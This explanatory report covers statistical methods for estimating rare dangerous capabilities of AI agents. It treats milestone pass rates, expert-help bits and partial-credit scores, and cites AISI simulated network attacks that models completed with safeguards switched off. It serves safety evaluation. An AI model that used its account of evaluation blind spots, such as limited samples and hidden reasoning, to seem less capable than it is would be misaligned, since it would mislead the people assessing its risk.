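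A high pass@k matters more for harms where each attempt can be checked quickly. Someone trying to break into a computer often finds out within seconds whether an attempt worked, but someone following instructions for a biological weapon might need weeks of laboratory work to discover that they were wrong, and couldn't repeat that thousands of times.

Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. Suppose that an attack succeeds 0.1% of the time, that defenders catch 1% of failed attempts, and that the attacker has to stop once caught. The chance of ever succeeding is then only about 9%, compared with nearly 100% if the attacker could keep trying indefinitely. But pass@k also assumes that attempts are independent. A real attacker can learn from errors and keep partial progress, and so may need far fewer attempts than the formula implies.

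### Why long agent tasks allow few attempts

Ten thousand attempts are affordable when each one is a short answer that a computer can check. An agent's attempts cost more because each one involves many actions and needs its own copy of the software or network the agent works on. To save money, Brown and colleagues made only 250 attempts per problem on SWE-bench Lite, which still raised an open model's success rate from 15.9% to 56%.

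"Large Language Monkeys" reports that one attempt cost $0.17 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. At that price, 10,000 attempts at each of the 300 problems, which were small repairs to a single file, would have cost about $510,000. For a hacking task on which an agent works for eight hours, ruling out a success rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, or 24,000 hours, which is nearly three years. Running the attempts in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. If each attempt cost $100, the evaluator would spend $300,000 on one task, one model and one harness, and would have to start again when any of them changed.

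Directing attempts to the hardest tasks saves some compute, but a success that happens once in 1,000 attempts is still unlikely to show up in 20. For long tasks, recording which milestones each attempt reaches usually takes less compute than repeated sampling.

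## Estimating full success from milestones and expert help

Evaluators can rarely run thousands of attempts at a long task, but they can test its parts separately. In 2024, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced two ways to do this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. In the milestone method, evaluators measure how often an agent passes each milestone and multiply the pass rates. In expert best-of-N, a human expert guides the agent through the task, and the evaluators convert the amount of help into a success probability. Either method can estimate the chance of success on a task that the agent has never completed.

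### Multiplying pass rates

The evaluator divides the task into milestones that the agent must pass in a fixed order. For each one, the evaluator sets up the computer as if the agent had just passed the previous milestone, runs the agent from there several times and records the pass rate. The evaluator then multiplies the pass rates to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

Suppose an agent has to retrieve the file from the practice server in the earlier example. It logs in 80% of the time. Starting from a logged-in state, it finds the file 50% of the time. Once it has found the file, it gets permission to read it 10% of the time, and once it has permission, it copies the file out 20% of the time:

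0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.008 = 0.8%

An agent with a 0.8% chance of completing the whole task has only a 15% chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. If the evaluator instead runs 20 attempts at each of the four milestones, the agent has an 87% chance of passing every milestone at least once. The estimate of full success, which is the product of the four pass rates, is then above zero. Unlike a count of milestones passed, this product also reflects how hard each milestone is.

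The milestone estimate also varies less. With 100 attempts at the whole task, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is about 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the 0.8% being measured. With 100 attempts at each milestone, it is about 0.3 points. Both methods take a similar amount of work, because each milestone is only part of the task.

If the agent never passes one of the milestones, the product is zero. Phuong and colleagues avoid this with a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every pass rate between 0% and 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After ten failures, the average estimate for that milestone is 1 in 12, or about 8%. They also calculate an upper limit. Given their starting assumption, the true success probability has a 97.5% chance of being below that limit.

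### Counting an expert's help in bits

In expert best-of-N, the agent proposes *N* possible actions at each step. The evaluators sort these from most to least probable according to the model, and an expert picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. The agent takes that action, and the process repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of steps.

An expert who accepts the model's top proposal helps less than one who has to go down the list to the tenth. Phuong and colleagues measure this help in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, learning that an event with probability *P* has happened provides −log₂ *P* bits.

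To use this rule, they need a probability for each position on the list. They assume that the expert picks position *i* with probability:

1 / (*i*(*i* + 1))

This equals 1/*i* − 1/(*i* + 1), so when the probabilities for all positions are added together, everything cancels except the first 1, and they sum to one as they should. The help at each step is then:

bits = log₂(*i*(*i* + 1))

The evaluators add up the bits over all the steps and convert the total back into a probability:

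success probability = 2^(−total bits)

| Position of the chosen action | Bits of help | Implied probability of the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 17% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 6.8 | 0.9% |
| 16 | 8.1 | 0.4% |

If the expert picks positions 1, 3, 1 and 2 over four steps, the help totals about 8.2 bits. The implied success probability is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 × 1/6, or about 0.35%.

The probabilities come from an assumption about the list, not from measurement, so a different assumption would give a different number of bits and a different success probability for the same choices.

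### How the estimates compared with observed success

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on tasks that agents could already do at least occasionally, so they could compare the estimates with real success rates. The ten tasks had two to eight milestones each and involved running code, using a computer terminal and solving logic and maths problems. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should favour the milestone method. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.

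Højmark and colleagues ran each task 100 times from start to finish and attempted each milestone 100 times. They started later milestones from randomly chosen runs in which the agent itself had passed the previous milestone, whereas Phuong and colleagues had started them from a human-written solution. For expert best-of-N, Højmark and colleagues made three runs per task, with 16 proposals at each step.

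They graded the full runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. Under the other rule, only the final answer counted. The table shows six of the tasks and the average of all ten.

| Task | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Success under the strict rule | Success by final answer | Estimate from expert help |
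|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying and running a program | 0.1% (0.3%) | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging a program | 36% (45%) | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% (48%) | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 77% (84%) | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 56% (65%) | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Doubling a number repeatedly | 95% (97%) | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44% | 46% | 58% | 3% |

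The milestone estimates matched the strict success rates well, with only one of the ten rates falling outside its 97.5% interval. But the estimates were below the final-answer success rate on every task, and on seven tasks that rate was above the interval's upper limit. Two of these misses were under 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs, but others were far too large to be chance.

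Højmark and colleagues describe this as low variance with a bias. Variance is how much an estimate would change across repeated tests, and bias is how far the average estimate would be from the true value. They prove that the milestone method never has higher variance than the same number of attempts at the whole task, provided the milestones are necessary. Low variance is dangerous when the bias is large, because the evaluator gets a narrow interval around the wrong number.

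Only one of the ten tasks had a success rate under 20%, so the experiment gives little evidence about rare successes, which these methods are meant to estimate. On that task, the milestone estimate was a tenth of the strict success rate and a thirtieth of the final-answer rate. Those two rates are based on only one and three successes, respectively, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

The expert method did much worse. Its estimates showed little correlation with the real success rates and were too low on every task. Højmark and colleagues left out runs that failed even with the expert's help, which can only have raised the averages.

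The expert method underestimates success mainly because it counts at least one bit for each step, however easy the step is. When the agent only had to keep doubling a number, it succeeded 96% of the time, but the method gave 0.4%. The formula gives that result if an expert accepts the top proposal eight times in a row, since 1/2⁸ is 0.39%. If nearly every proposal at some step would work, the probability for that step should be close to 100%, but the formula can't go above 50%.

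No conversion table can fix this, because an agent can have different success rates on tasks with the same number of bits. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", to the end of an easy task. Ten of these would add at least ten bits and divide the estimated success probability by at least 1,024, while the agent would succeed about as often as before. With enough trivial steps, the easy task would have as many bits as a hard one.

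In principle, the formula can also give estimates that are too high. Suppose only 0.1% of proposals would work at some step. The expert will usually find no working proposal among 16, and the run will fail. But if one does appear, the formula gives the step a probability of at least 0.4%. Leaving out the failed runs would then hide how unlikely the success was.

The bits might still be useful for comparing successive models on the same task, if the number of steps stays about the same and the same expert makes the choices. An expert can also get an agent past a stage where it would otherwise always stop, so evaluators can see how it handles later stages. But an expert has to read up to 16 proposals at every step, which makes expert best-of-N much harder to scale than the milestone method.

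### Other routes, recovery and shared causes

The two grading rules differ because agents found other ways to succeed. In 33 of the 100 scavenger hunts and 33 of the 100 freon runs, the agent got the final answer right without submitting every milestone correctly and in order. Multiplying milestone pass rates gives the chance of succeeding by one route, and other routes can only raise the overall chance. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse on realistic tasks. In a large program with several bugs, for example, an agent could reasonably fix any of them first.

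An agent can also correct its mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats *p*^*N*, the chance of getting *N* independent steps right, as only a baseline. It accounts for recovery with a simple model in which an agent is on track, off track because of an error, or beyond recovery.

If an agent makes an error on 3% of steps, it will complete a 50-step task without an error only 22% of the time. Suppose that, once off track, it has at each step a 45% chance of fixing the problem and a 5% chance of failing for good. It will then finish the 50 steps on track 82% of the time. An evaluator who stops a run at the first missed milestone would not see these recoveries.

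Errors can also lead to more errors. In SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model edit software, GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Some of the difference may be because edits fail more often on harder problems. Even so, an agent that starts from a prepared state has an advantage over one that has to work from its own errors, so milestone estimates can be too high as well as too low.

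The largest mistakes can arise when steps share a cause of success or failure. Suppose one hidden factor, such as whether the agent chooses a sensible plan at the start, decides every step of a run and is favourable with probability *r*. An evaluator who tests two steps separately, each from a fresh start, finds a pass rate of *r* for each and multiplies them to get *r*². But in a real run, both steps succeed or fail together, so the true success probability is *r*. If *r* is 10%, the estimate for two steps is 1% instead of 10%. For four steps it is 0.01%, a thousand times too low.

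Dependence between steps can also make the multiplied estimate too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example in which one coin toss decides two steps. If both steps need heads, the agent succeeds half the time, but if one needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds. Each step has a 50% pass rate either way, so multiplying gives 25% in both cases. Something similar could happen on the practice server if a noisy way of logging in also triggered an alarm that locked the file.

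Multiplying the pass rates gives the exact probability of full success if each rate comes from runs that passed all the earlier steps. Højmark and colleagues came closer to this by restarting the agent from its own successful runs. The saved transcript can carry the agent's good plan over to the next milestone, whereas a human-written starting state carries over nothing about the agent. But if the agent has never passed a milestone, there are no successful runs to restart from, so evaluators have to use a human-written state in the cases where they most need an estimate.

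*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measured the effect on longer tasks. It tests agents on chains of up to 20 dependent segments of work with software services, and compares their success on whole chains with their success on each segment alone. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments on average. If failures were independent, it would complete about 35% of the 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across all the models, the prediction that assumes independence was accurate for two-segment chains (84.4% predicted, 84.3% observed) but much too low for 20-segment chains (41.4% predicted, 74.4% observed).

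Part of this gap comes from the grading, because the benchmark checks only a chain's final result and the earlier results that later segments depend on. The other likely reason is that models that handle the early segments in a given software environment tend to handle the later ones too. The benchmark doesn't show how much each contributes.

### Borrowing from rare-event sampling

The milestone method closely resembles subset simulation, a technique engineers use to estimate the chance of failures too rare to observe directly. Højmark and colleagues recommend adapting this kind of method to agents.

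*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a version called adaptive multilevel splitting. The method starts with a large set of random cases and scores each by how close it came to the rare event. It discards the lowest-scoring cases, replaces them with altered copies of the rest, and repeats the process with a higher cutoff until the remaining cases show the event. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survived each round. If half the cases survive each of 20 rounds, the estimate is about one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) similarly applies subset simulation to prompts and responses.

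These methods take their levels from a score, so nobody has to decide in advance which steps a successful run must include. But they will probably discard an unusual route that scores poorly until its last step. To use them on an agent, evaluators would need a score that tracks progress and would have to copy half-finished runs along with the state of the computer.

### What forty failures can rule out

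Sometimes the agent never passes a milestone. On Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task, which had four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone. From each model's forty failures, the milestone method gave an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial would succeed.

A real user could try more than once. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) count each try at one milestone as an attempt. They calculated how many attempts an agent could make before the same forty failures were no longer enough to conclude, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of finishing was at most 1%. The answer is 185 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed.

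To see why, suppose the pass rate *p* is the same at all four milestones. The earlier formula for a row of failures then gives the highest pass rate that the record leaves plausible at 97.5% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%

If failures erase all progress, the agent has to pass four milestones in a row, with probability 0.088⁴, or about 0.006%. In *B* attempts, a run of four passes could end at any of *B* − 3 attempts, so the total risk is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.006%. This stays below 1% up to 169 attempts. A more exact calculation, which relies on a computer-assisted proof and also covers unequal pass rates, raises the limit to 185 attempts.

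If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four passes in total, with any number of failures in between. At an 8.8% pass rate, the chance of at least four passes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The difference soon becomes enormous:

| Attempts | Chance of finishing if failures erase all progress | Chance of finishing if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.26% | 65% |
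| 185 | 1.0% | over 99.9% |

These chances assume the highest equal pass rate consistent with the forty failures, so they aren't forecasts for the two Gemini models, whose real pass rates may have been close to zero.

When success is rare and the agent makes many attempts, the chance of finishing *k* milestones is roughly:

- *B* × *p*^*k* if failures erase all progress
- (*B* × *p*)^*k* / *k*! if progress is kept

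With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first formula and multiplies it by 16 in the second. More testing also raises the limit on attempts much less if progress is kept. If the agent had failed 20 times at each milestone instead of 10, the limit would rise from 169 to 2,427 with full resets (before any computer-assisted extension), but only from 10 to 19 with progress kept.

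This makes the original figure of 1 in 2,700 much less reassuring. The figure covers one trial and doesn't apply to an agent that resumes where it left off, and Phuong and colleagues never claimed that it did. If each trial starts from scratch and is independent of the others, 27 complete trials would have at most about a 1% chance of producing a success. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Phuong and colleagues' result is Bayesian and depends on the starting assumption about pass rates, while the later analysis limits how often the procedure would wrongly certify an unsafe agent.

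Many real tasks fall between the two extremes. When defenders throw an intruder out of a network, the intruder loses the connection but may keep a password. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model this with checkpoints, so that a failure erases only the progress since the last checkpoint. When the agent has many attempts, the longest stretch without a checkpoint matters most, because the agent will almost certainly get through the short stretches eventually.

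### Assumptions to disclose

The guarantee of 185 or 10 attempts also depends on assumptions that evaluators can't test with the forty failures. They should state these assumptions alongside any estimate of full success from milestones, and can check some of them on similar tasks that the agent sometimes completes.

- **Mandatory order.** The agent must have to pass every milestone, in the given order, with no other route. Evaluators can read the successful runs to see whether any skipped a milestone. If a third of them did, as in the freon task, the estimate is a lower bound at best.
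- **Representative starting states.** The agent must do no better in real use than it did from the prepared states. Evaluators should say who produced those states, and could test the agent from both human-written and agent-made ones to see how much the pass rate changes.
- **No shared cause.** The pass rate at a milestone must not depend on a hidden factor that also affects the others. A whole-task success rate well above the product of the pass rates is a warning sign, though other routes can cause the same gap. For a guarantee like that of Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, an average pass rate isn't enough. The agent's chance of passing must stay below the assumed limit whatever has happened earlier, which rules out an agent that learns from its failures.
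- **The cost of a failed attempt.** Evaluators should say how many attempts the estimate covers, whether an attempt means one milestone or the whole task, and what the agent loses when it fails. If they don't know what it would lose in real use, they should assume that it keeps its progress.

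## Step counts and graded scores on long tasks

Many evaluators give an agent points for each part of the task it completes and report the total, which is simpler than multiplying pass rates. This partial-credit score isn't meant to be a probability, but it is useful as a warning only if it rises before agents start finishing the task.

### Building a partial-credit score

To build the score, evaluators choose checkpoints, decide how to detect each one, and assign it points. They must also decide whether a later checkpoint counts if the agent skipped an earlier one.

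*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The original OSWorld gave pass-fail scores, but the new version has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Programs detect most of them by inspecting the files and records the agent leaves. An AI model judges the rest, which carry 11.5% of the points. Two people also complete each task to see whether the checkpoints cover the main work and have balanced weights.

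OSWorld 2.0 checks only the final state, in no fixed order, so an agent can earn credit by any valid route. *CyScenarioBench*, a hacking benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models, instead arranges each scenario as a tree showing which steps depend on others.

These choices can change which agent looks better. Suppose two agents each try to file an expense claim. Agent A submits the claim but overlooks an email that changes the account code. Agent B finds the email and enters the right code, then runs out of time.

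| Checkpoint | Points | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the claim form | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Finds the receipt | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Enters the correct amount | 15 | Yes | Yes |
| Enters the correct account code | 30 | No | Yes |
| Attaches the right documents | 15 | Yes | No |
| Submits the claim | 25 | Yes | No |

Both agents fail the task, but the graded scores differ widely:

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
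|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 0% | 0% |
| Share of checkpoints passed | 83% | 67% |
| Weighted points | 70% | 60% |
| Furthest checkpoint reached | 100% | 67% |
| Checkpoints passed before the first miss | 50% | 67% |

Scoring by the furthest checkpoint reached gives Agent A full marks for a claim that the finance department would reject. Counting only the checkpoints passed before the first miss puts Agent B ahead, but ignores the two later steps that Agent A did correctly. If no step can be done without the earlier ones, both scores equal the total number of checkpoints passed, and the only choice left is how to weight the steps.

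### Full and partial scores on the same runs

*RSIAgent* (2026), which tests self-improving agents on OSWorld 2.0, sets out the two usual ways of summarising a benchmark. If each of *N* tasks gets a score *s* between 0 and 1:

partial score = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*_N) / *N*

full-completion score = (number of tasks with *s* = 1) / *N*

A completed task adds the same amount to both scores. If *F* is the full-completion score and *U* is the average score on the tasks the agent didn't complete, then:

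partial score = *F* + (1 − *F*) × *U*

The partial score is therefore never lower than the full score, and it is usually much higher. OSWorld 2.0 reports both scores for each model. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, one action per step | 18.5% | 49.3% | 38% |
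| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action per step | 13.9% | 49.1% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action per step | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| MiniMax M3, one action per step | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% |

Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 on both measures, but someone who compared Opus 4.8's 20.6% on one with GPT-5.5's 49.5% on the other would think GPT-5.5 was more than twice as good. Two partial scores may not be comparable either, because some researchers use only part of the benchmark. *RSIAgent*, for instance, covers only the 82 tasks that run offline.

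Partial scores separate the strong models from the weak ones but rank the strong ones poorly. Four of the setups in the table have partial scores within 0.6 points of each other, while their full-completion scores range from 13.0% to 18.5%. With several actions per step, GPT-5.5 finishes fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 but has a higher partial score because it gets further on the tasks it doesn't finish.

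With one action per step, the partial score rose by only 0.2 points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, while full completion rose by 4.6 points. A forecaster who saw only the partial scores would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. But the rise in full completion amounts to five tasks, so some of it could be chance.

Partial scores are most useful on tasks that no model completes. In OSWorld 2.0's comparison by task length, no model completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, but models still earned substantial partial credit on the longest tasks.

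These results don't show whether a high partial score predicts that later models will fully succeed, because OSWorld 2.0 takes the partial and full scores from the same runs. The two scores are also bound to agree somewhat, since every completed task raises both.

Agents' Last Exam is another benchmark with partial credit. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as having more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields, with graders that compare an agent's files with hidden reference answers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* adds that this lead is in partial credit, and that Astra's score covers 122 tasks while Fable's covers 113. If Astra averaged 50 points above its overall score on the nine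 extra tasks, its lead on the shared tasks would be about 1.5 points.

### "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published counts of the steps AI agents complete in "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The agent starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

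In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a program records how many steps of the attack each agent completes. The agent learns only whether it has finished the whole attack, so it can't use the step count as a guide.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

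The step counts were cheap to obtain. AISI later put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so ten attempts cost roughly $850.

Ten attempts per model are too few to separate the models clearly by pass-fail results. If both were equally likely to succeed, all three successes in the 20 attempts would come from Mythos Preview about 11% of the time. The six-step difference is further evidence that Mythos Preview was better.

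However, that difference came mostly from the attempts that succeeded. Three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps that Mythos Preview completed. The seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview sometimes got past whatever had stopped the older model and then completed the task.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

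#### The effect of the token budget

A step count also depends on how many tokens the agent can use. McFadyen and colleagues measured the average share of the 32 steps that each of five models had completed at every point up to 100 million tokens. Three of the models, GPT-5.1 Codex, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were still making progress when the tokens ran out, so their reported averages understate how far they could have got with a larger budget.

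The other two levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 did so because it lacked the ability to go further, and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint because it was already completing most of the steps. They counted a model as levelling off if its score was rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. On a 32-step task, that means the last doubling of the token budget added less than a tenth of a step on average. The older Mythos Preview checkpoint in AISI's April results was still improving at 100 million tokens.

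AISI's April chart needs care for the same reason. AISI gave two of the oldest models, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, at most 10 million tokens per attempt, so a fair comparison has to use the newer models' step counts at 10 million tokens, not 100 million.

### What an observer could have forecast

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. In February, about two months before the first complete attack, every model's pass-fail score was zero, but Opus 4.6's step count would have shown that models could get halfway through the attack and were still improving with more tokens.

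It would have been much harder to forecast how often the next model would finish, or even how often Opus 4.6 itself might. An average of 16 steps is consistent with very different success probabilities:

| How the attempts turn out | Average steps | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt stops after step 16 | 16 | 0% |
| Every step is equally hard, with a 95.3% pass rate | 16 | 22% |
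| Half the attempts finish and half fail at the first step | 16 | 50% |

The middle row assumes that an attempt ends at the first step the agent can't pass. If the pass rate is *q*, the average number of steps completed is:

*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … + *q*³²

This equals 16 when *q* is about 0.953, so the chance of finishing all 32 steps is 0.953³², or about 22%. A model with that success rate would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6's ten failures don't rule it out. For Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps, the same calculation gives a 46% chance of finishing, compared with the 3 in 10 that AISI observed. Both models finished less often than we would expect if all steps were equally hard. A few steps may be much harder than the rest, but with so few attempts the shortfall could also be chance.

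The spread of results helps narrow these possibilities. AISI's charts show the worst and best attempts as well as the average. A best attempt that stops one or two steps from the end is a stronger warning than an average of 16 steps alone.

Forecasting when a model will first complete all 32 steps is also hard. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. That suggests Opus 4.5 completed roughly 11 steps and Opus 4.6, three months later, about five more. A straight line through those two points reaches 22 steps around June 2026 and all 32 near the end of the year. But Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and had already completed all 32 three times.

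A line through two approximate points is a poor forecast, and even an accurate one would only show when the average reaches 32, which requires every attempt to succeed. An attacker may need just one success, so anyone using step counts as a warning should expect the first complete attempt well before the average reaches 32.

AISI's own forecasting measure also underestimated progress. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete reliably, and in February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend. In May, AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

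On The Last Ones, step counts showed progress before any model finished, and the model with the highest average step count was the first to finish. One task and one first completion can't show how often step counts rise without a completion following, or how long before a first completion they usually rise.

### Equal credit for unequal steps

Counting steps gives each one equal weight, however hard it is. Suppose a task has ten steps that must be done in order, and all are easy except the seventh, which is very hard. As models improve, the average number of steps they complete might rise from 2 to 4 to 6, stay at 6 for several generations, and then jump to 10 when a model learns to do the hard step. The early rise measures progress only on the easy steps, so an observer who extends the line will forecast success too early. Later, an observer who takes the flat stretch as a limit will fail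 to predict the jump.

AISI's two main simulations show that step count is a poor guide to difficulty. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes one of them, "Cooling Tower", as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It has less than a quarter as many steps as the other, The Last Ones, but no model finished it until the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

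The earlier checkpoint had failed at Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network. When steps come in a fixed order, an early failure doesn't show how well an agent would do at the later ones.

Even when a model clearly stalls, AISI says its step curves can't show whether the model lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep a long plan going. The difference matters for a forecast because one new model or one outside expert might supply a missing skill, while trouble with long plans would probably affect every later step.

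One remedy is to weight steps by difficulty. If an agent must pass every step, the logarithm of its success probability is the sum of the logarithms of its pass rates, so a natural weight for a step with pass rate *q* is −ln *q*. In the ten-step example, suppose a typical model passes each easy step 95% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. Each easy step then gets a weight of 0.05 and the hard one gets 4.6, which is 91% of the total. A model that passes every step except the hard one would score 9% instead of 90%.

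These weights require a pass rate for the hard step. If every model fails that step, evaluators can't measure one and would have to use human completion times or expert judgement instead. The weights may also suit one model and not another. For example, no single set can describe the difficulty for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Opus 4.7 on tasks that require visual precision (51.2% against 43.9%), but a lower one on tasks where the agent has to know when to ask the user a question (43.1% against 52.0%).

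Evaluators who choose weights after seeing the results could pick the ones that give the smoothest curve. It is safer to fix the weights in advance and publish the results for each step, so that others can see where attempts end.

### A simulation with no planned route

The Last Ones has a list of steps because its designers planted a route through the network. AISI's hardest simulation, "Zero Energy", has stronger security and no planted route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

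In December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so the result may overstate how well they would do from the planned starting point. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and there were no human defenders.

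The same change of model looked more gradual on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on CyScenarioBench rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On the hard challenges in another of Irregular's test suites, the rate rose from 17% to 39%, and neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. An average over many tasks moves gradually because models master the tasks at different times. It can show that capability is rising quickly without showing which task models will master next.

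The published results for Zero Energy cover only full success, so they don't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol came close. A step count would be harder to build here because nobody knew in advance what steps a successful attack would take. Evaluators could still record milestones that almost any successful attack would reach, such as control of a first machine, but these would be few and far apart.

Once a model succeeds on every attempt, step counts and pass-fail scores can't show further improvement, so evaluators need measures such as time and cost. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median successful attempt took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

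## Signals that work without token probabilities

Anyone who can run an agent can count the steps it completes. Likelihood measures require token probabilities, which many outside evaluators can't see and which are hard to interpret on some tasks.

### What outside evaluators get

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as log-probabilities, or the ability to finetune the model. White-box access includes all of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

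External evaluators often get only black-box access, partly because outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out commercial secrets, such as a model's size and design. Some companies have shared log-probabilities in the past, and Charnock and colleagues think leading companies could safely offer grey-box access now. External evaluators have not yet tried white-box access on closed models.

Evaluators also get little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 over 10 business days in 2026. Token probabilities would be especially useful in a short evaluation because they give precise estimates from fewer samples. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the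 raw reasoning, but not to token probabilities.

An interface that returns log-probabilities may still not let an evaluator score a reference solution. Scoring one requires probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, and many such interfaces return them only for text the model has just written.

### When token probabilities have no clear meaning

Many recent models reason at length before answering. The probability of a correct answer is then a sum over everything the model might have written first:

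*P*(answer) = sum over all possible reasoning of *P*(reasoning) × *P*(answer, given that reasoning)

When a model reasons before answering, its chance of success is a sum over every piece of reasoning it might produce. There are too many to add up, so evaluators have to sample some of them. Suppose that 1% of a model's reasoning is sound, and that it answers correctly 90% of the time after sound reasoning and 0.1% of the time after unsound reasoning. Its chance of success is about 1%, but an evaluator who samples 20 pieces of reasoning has an 82% chance of seeing only unsound ones and estimating 0.1%. If the company hides the reasoning, an outsider can't make even this estimate.

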